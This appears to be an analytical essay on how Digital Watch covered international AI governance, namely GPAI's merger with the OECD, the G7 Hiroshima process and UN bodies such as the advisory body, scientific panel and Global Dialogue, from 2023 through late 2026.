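Digital Watch's outdated profile of GPAI describes the arrangement before the merger, when a Steering Committee of five government and six non-government members drew up work plans and set up working groups. Non-government members had a narrow majority on a body with some real functions, whereas the new Steering Group only advises. Experts can still run projects outside the official programme, but they have to find their own money, use a separate brand and give governments three weeks to comment first.

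### "Equal footing" and its limits

The concept note defines "equal footing" as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of the partnership's operation. India and Senegal therefore have the same say as the United States over the work programme, publications and the admission of new members. Because the Plenary decides by consensus, each can also block a decision. The note also promises that citizens of all member countries will be able to apply for secretariat jobs, which matters because the secretariat drafts most of the documents.

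Countries outside the OECD have held leading positions since then. Under the transition plan, India would co-chair the Plenary with Slovakia for the rest of 2024, and Serbia would co-chair it in 2025. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, led the February 2026 ministers' meeting with a Korean counterpart, according to GPAI (2026).

GPAI's members have equal standing only within the partnership. GPAI works under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations, and although its members approve its budget, that budget is part of the overall OECD budget. The OECD Council adopts any revision of the AI Principles, on which GPAI's work is based. India can veto a GPAI report but has no vote in the Council on revisions to the principles.

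According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a country that applies today must also adhere to the Recommendation itself. It must show that it plays a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights" and can nominate qualified experts. Some existing members did not have to adhere to the Recommendation. India, Senegal and Serbia were not on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023, but they had accepted principles copied word for word from the OECD's into an annex to GPAI's terms of reference, and this was sufficient under the merger.

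The OECD does not say how a country proves any of this, so existing members have wide discretion. The first two countries admitted were Malta and Saudi Arabia, which the OECD lists as joining in February 2026. Both had already adhered to the Principles, Malta by 2020 and Saudi Arabia eight months before it joined. Adherence alone does not bring membership, since Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all adhered by the end of 2023 and none of them belongs to GPAI.

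### Digital Watch on GPAI, and how its profiles age

Digital Watch has little coverage of these events. Its articles on the New Delhi merger, if it has published any, are hard to find. CADE, a separate DiploFoundation project, has a short notice, *Global Partnership on AI launched*, that correctly names the founders, the four working groups and the two original research centres.

The GPAI profile was accurate for the period before the merger. By December 2025, its member list was missing 16 countries, its account of the governing bodies was wrong, and it did not mention the Tokyo centre. One of the missing countries was Switzerland, whose government helped set up the platform behind Digital Watch. An editor biased towards the observatory's backers would be unlikely to leave Switzerland out, so the errors are much more likely to come from neglect than from any view of GPAI.

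Digital Watch's emerging-technology profile of the OECD, from about 2020, gives an outdated figure of 36 OECD member countries without a date, so a reader could easily repeat it as current. The profile does date its figure for the countries that had endorsed the AI Principles ("over 40", "as of March 2020"), so readers can see that it is old and look for a newer one.

News ages differently from a profile because readers take it as an account of a particular day. The May 2024 update's count of 47 adherents will still be correct for that month even if the total reaches 60. A profile is written in the present tense, so it becomes less accurate as its subject changes unless somebody edits it. Digital Watch would need a lot of staff time to keep all its profiles current.

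Other reference sources have the same problem. On the day of the 2024 revision, Giardini and Fritz listed 36 OECD members and eight others as adherents, which matches the OECD's list from 2020, and the OECD's own overview apparently omitted Saudi Arabia for more than a year. The old profile still explains the Principles better than the news updates do. It states that the Principles "are not binding" and describes the expert group that prepared them, while both updates on the Principles omit this information.

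Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future* (2026) was already wrong when published, because it describes GPAI as "launched by the G7". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) used the same phrase on 21 February, so both probably took it from a Saudi announcement. Canada and France did promote the idea while they chaired the G7 in 2018 and 2019, but half of the 14 founding countries were outside the G7. Digital Watch could have corrected the error using the founder list in its sister project.

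## How Digital Watch set these groups beside the United Nations

In 2023 Digital Watch's writers did not treat the United Nations as a rival to the G7 or the OECD. In September they expected a new UN body on AI and thought it could learn from the G7. In November they described a UN expert group that would fill the gaps between existing efforts. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a forum open to every state, but it has not created an agency. Much of Digital Watch's later coverage reports what UN officials said about these plans, so readers have to check whose opinion they are reading.

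### "When, not if" in September 2023

Digital Watch published *DW Weekly #129* on 25 September 2023, during the UN General Assembly's annual debate. In it, Stephanie Borg Psaila wrote that momentum for an AI body under the UN was growing and that the debate had made such a body "a matter of when, not if".

Borg Psaila's evidence was weaker than this. More than a third of the leaders who had spoken were worried about the risks of AI, but a leader can worry about AI without wanting a UN agency. The supporters she listed also wanted different things. France's president had called for an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but has no power over anyone. Spain offered to host an agency. OpenAI wanted a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but she pointed out that this was only for future superintelligence.

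The headline, "ready to host global AI body", went further than the UN's own position. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said in the debate that the UN was ready to host discussions, "depending on the decisions of member states". The headline had some basis, since he had welcomed calls for a new body in July, but it left out this condition.

Borg Psaila presented the G7 as an example for the UN to follow. She warned that an overambitious mandate could stall a new body, as had happened in talks on autonomous weapons. A light mandate could make the body "toothless", she said, but would have a better chance. She called the Hiroshima AI Process and the Council of Europe's work "good examples of finding common denominators".

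Even so, she seems to have applied an easier test to the UN. In May the weekly had called the G7's progress "negligible" after its leaders agreed to set up a working group, but in September she accepted speeches as evidence of momentum at the UN. This is the clearest sign of a slant towards the UN in the 2023 newsletters, although the September article also praised the G7 and warned that the UN moves slowly.

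Half of her forecast came true. The UN created a panel resembling the IPCC in August 2025 but has not created an agency. The High-level Advisory Body, the UN's expert group on AI governance, did not include an agency among the seven recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The group had heard during its consultations that monitoring and enforcement would first need a treaty, and that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution those powers.

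### A body to close gaps

Digital Watch covered the UN's High-level Advisory Body in early November 2023, in an issue that led with the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that the body's 39 members would assess governance initiatives around the world, find the gaps and work out how to bridge them. Digital Watch commented that the group apparently would concentrate on closing gaps and would not release another set of AI principles.

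This makes the UN a coordinator and assumes the G7 and OECD texts will remain in place. Guterres described the relationship similarly at Bletchley Park. According to Northeast Herald's *At UK's AI Summit, Antonio Guterres says risks outweigh rewards*, the group would work in tandem with EU and G7 initiatives.

The editors were technically wrong about the principles. The group published five in December 2023, but they cover how institutions should govern AI, for example "inclusively, by and for the benefit of all", rather than how developers should build it, so they do not compete with the OECD's. Digital Watch's copy of the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) shows that the group also took its definition of AI from the OECD.

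The November issue reported that the countries at Bletchley Park had agreed to form an expert panel on AI risk, which the British prime minister compared with the IPCC. Six weeks earlier, the weekly had named the IPCC as a possible model for the UN's new body. The 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley had agreed on something similar outside the UN, almost two years before the General Assembly did. The newsletter missed this more interesting connection and did not discuss what it meant for "when, not if".

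### The case for each side

Smaller groups have been much faster than the UN. The G7 went from launching the Hiroshima AI Process to the Code of Conduct in little more than five months. A UN roadmap proposed the High-level Advisory Body in 2020, but Guterres did not form it until October 2023. By the time the General Assembly created its scientific panel, companies had already published their first reports on the G7 code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN, because a voluntary text for companies is easier to agree on than a permanent institution for 193 states.

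Members of a small group can also have more in common. Kirton (2026) argues in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that all G7 leaders want to keep China from winning the AI race and to protect children online, and that companies want to avoid eight different sets of rules. Kirton, who works at the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, puts members' compliance with the AI and digital commitments of their 2025 summit at 91%. That is a good record, but it doesn't show that the commitments were demanding, because governments tend to promise what they expect to do anyway.

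Finally, the G7 includes the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a government can regulate a company on its own territory without waiting for other countries. The High-level Advisory Body accepted part of this case, calling selectivity "understandable at an early stage of governance", when countries are still experimenting and competing over norms.

It argues for the UN on grounds of fairness and effectiveness. People in countries outside these groups will live with the results of AI but have no say in the rules. The major initiatives also gave little attention to subjects such as access to computing power, training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. On effectiveness, the High-level Advisory Body argued that "selective plurilateralism can limit the achievement of its own goals". A ban on a dangerous use of AI, for example, would be enforceable only if countries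 everywhere accepted it.

The two arguments apply to different tasks. A reporting system for a few dozen companies does not need 193 governments, and waiting for them would have delayed it for years. But a ban must cover at least every country where a developer could continue the banned work. China is the obvious difficulty for the G7, because it belongs to the UN and signed the Bletchley Declaration but has no part in the Hiroshima AI Process.

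### How many states the smaller groups leave out

The High-level Advisory Body checked which UN members had taken part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. The seven initiatives were the OECD AI Principles, the G20's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a GPAI ministerial declaration from 2022, a G7 ministers' statement from 2023, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

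| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 |

The regional figures add up, but the first headline number is less informative than the second. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, only G7 countries could have taken part in all seven initiatives, so the first number could not have exceeded seven. Removing that statement would leave the 118 unchanged, because every G7 country also took part in the other six initiatives.

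The count of 118 countries excludes regional efforts, such as the African Union's, and everything done at the UN, so these countries may still have cooperated internationally on AI. It also records whether a government endorsed a text, not whether it influenced the text, so a country that only signed the Seoul declaration counts as a participant.

According to draft slides on the UN group's work, posted on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, only nine of the 118 countries were among the top 60 AI nations. Most countries with substantial AI activity therefore belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives, and the people left out were mainly those who will use AI systems built elsewhere. This weakens the argument about effectiveness more than the argument about fairness.

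Digital Watch republished *Governing AI for Humanity*, so its readers could find the figure of 118. But they could not learn from the republished report alone how the UN group chose its sample or why the figure of seven means so little.

### Whether the smaller groups are opening up

Defenders of the G7 and GPAI can reply that both have become more open since the count. The G7 has done so mainly through the HAIP Friends Group, which Japan started in 2024 for governments inside and outside the G7 that support the Hiroshima AI Process. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers (2026) welcomed the "further expansion of its membership from developing countries" and an action plan from March.

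The Friends Group includes countries that the earlier initiatives missed, but mostly as recipients. The G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to a ministers' declaration, refers to the "dissemination, adoption, and application" of the principles and the code among partner countries, which are ways of spreading a finished text. G7 leaders promised in 2023 to review and update both texts themselves, and membership in the Friends Group does not give a government a vote on the changes.

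GPAI gives its members an equal say, but its growth has not brought in any of the 118 countries counted as non-participants. The 16 OECD countries that joined through the merger already counted as participants. So did Malta, as an adherent to the OECD AI Principles, and Saudi Arabia, as a member of the G20.

The G7 also invites other countries to its summits. For the 2026 meeting in Evian, France included India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea in the preliminary discussions, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. This has some value because these countries can give their views before the leaders decide. But the invitation depends on the host, and the United States takes over that role in 2027.

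The High-level Advisory Body acknowledged in a footnote that the OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima AI Process were open to outsiders, but doubted that this would bring in enough countries quickly enough. So far, that doubt has proved justified for GPAI. The Friends Group has attracted more countries, though it gives its members much less influence.

### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. In it they committed to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two of the High-level Advisory Body's seven recommendations. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, and the Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Miami Herald reported that it was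 not meant to produce a treaty.

Attendance was the Dialogue's main achievement. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 country delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. Only 75 UN members had taken part in any of the seven earlier initiatives, so if all the delegations came from UN members, at least 88 represented countries that had taken part in none. No G7 or GPAI meeting has come close to that attendance. However, the result was a summary by the two chairs, and the next session is not until May 2027, although the High-level Advisory Body had recommended two a year.

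Digital Watch's reports on the General Assembly show how its approach had changed by then. In September 2023 Borg Psaila had used the leaders' speeches to make a forecast. In September 2025 *Digital on Day 3 of UNGA80*, one of a series that the observatory calls "hybrid AI–human reports", listed statements in bullet points with the country's name after each. The report on the second day noted that Guyana and Costa Rica had welcomed the panel and the Dialogue. Readers can see which countries supported what, which was hard to do in 2023.

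The introductions are less carefully written. The one for the third day calls the need for global cooperation and shared standards "a common thread". Some of the bullets below it fit that description, but others are about capitalism's misuse of AI (Bolivia) or algorithms that isolate people (Ghana).

Digital Watch mostly reported what officials said about the Dialogue itself. In April 2026, *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported their view that it would complement existing initiatives and not centralise them. Gill called it a "dialogue of dialogues". Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the chairs, wanted to connect existing efforts without duplicating them. A May update, *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva*, described the programme. Both articles attribute their claims properly and are consistent with the coordinator's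 role that the editors had described in November 2023, but neither names the G7, the OECD or GPAI as one of the efforts to be coordinated.

UN officials sometimes describe the relationship less gently. In a speech that the United Nations published before the panel existed, Guterres said the UN forum would be "complementing existing mechanisms such as the OECD AI Principles, G7" and GPAI. But in Shanghai in July 2026 he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", according to UN News (2026). *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), a Digital Watch session report from India in February, reports a similar remark, that a few wealthy countries or billionaires cannot decide AI's future alone. The April article does not show this sharper side of the UN's position.

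The editors show their own enthusiasm in an unsigned analysis, *Why Geneva's AI week matters more than a single summit*. It describes three events in Geneva that July: the Dialogue, a UN technology summit and a UN forum on the information society. It concludes that separate debates on AI "are beginning to merge", mainly on the evidence that the events share a week and a city. The analysis also says that the Dialogue "carries far more weight than a ceremonial UN gathering", citing the opinion of CSIS, a US think tank.

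Unlike the 2023 coverage, this 2026 analysis discusses how influence over future rules is distributed without mentioning the G7, the OECD or GPAI, which had written most of the existing rules. In 2023, Borg Psaila had discussed the UN and the G7 together and thought one could learn from the other. Digital Watch has Swiss government backing and so an obvious reason to be pleased about Geneva's role, and the slant is easier to see here than in anything from 2023. *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026), a Digital Watch article from March, has the same emphasis.

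Coverage of the G7 became less critical over the same period. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #165* (2024) summarised the leaders' communiqué from that year's Italian summit, including a planned credential for organisations that support the Code of Conduct. It did not assess the value of the commitments, as the weeklies of 2023 would have. It also reported that the G7 supported a UN programme as the future format for talks on cybersecurity, which shows that the seven countries sometimes prefer the UN.

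### From Evian to Bridgetown

The G7's summit at Evian, from 15 to 17 June 2026, showed both the power of a small group and the limits of what its members share. Leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and companies from every G7 country. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced US models. The UN cannot offer countries comparable access.

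The other G7 members had recently learned how much they depended on the United States. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, and that the company shut them down worldwide. Kirton instead describes the measure as an executive order that barred people connected to other G7 members from the best US models. By either account, the United States acted against the interests of its closest partners three days before meeting them, which is evidence against the claim that G7 governments want the same things.

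A trusted partners scheme would also make the group more selective. The Code of Conduct is public, and a company in Kenya can follow it without anyone's permission, but the United States can grant one country access to a model and refuse another. Bitter concludes that the G7's framework excludes China and that the Evian summit left its claim to universal legitimacy unresolved. The G7 leaders nevertheless opened their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) by reaffirming their commitment to "multilateral cooperation", the term Digital Watch had used for the G7's agenda in 2023.

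At the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked for more than a dialogue. He urged UN members to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

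Independent evaluation would supply the outside checks that the G7's Reporting Framework lacks, and in that sense the proposal still complements the smaller groups. But a UN testing regime would also give 193 states a say over models that a few of them now control, and after Evian the United States seems unlikely to agree to that quickly.

Digital Watch articles on Evian and Bridgetown are hard to find, though the observatory may well have reported both.

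The deadline is very tight by UN standards. After the Global Digital Compact, governments took eleven months to settle the terms of a panel and a forum that cannot bind anyone. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
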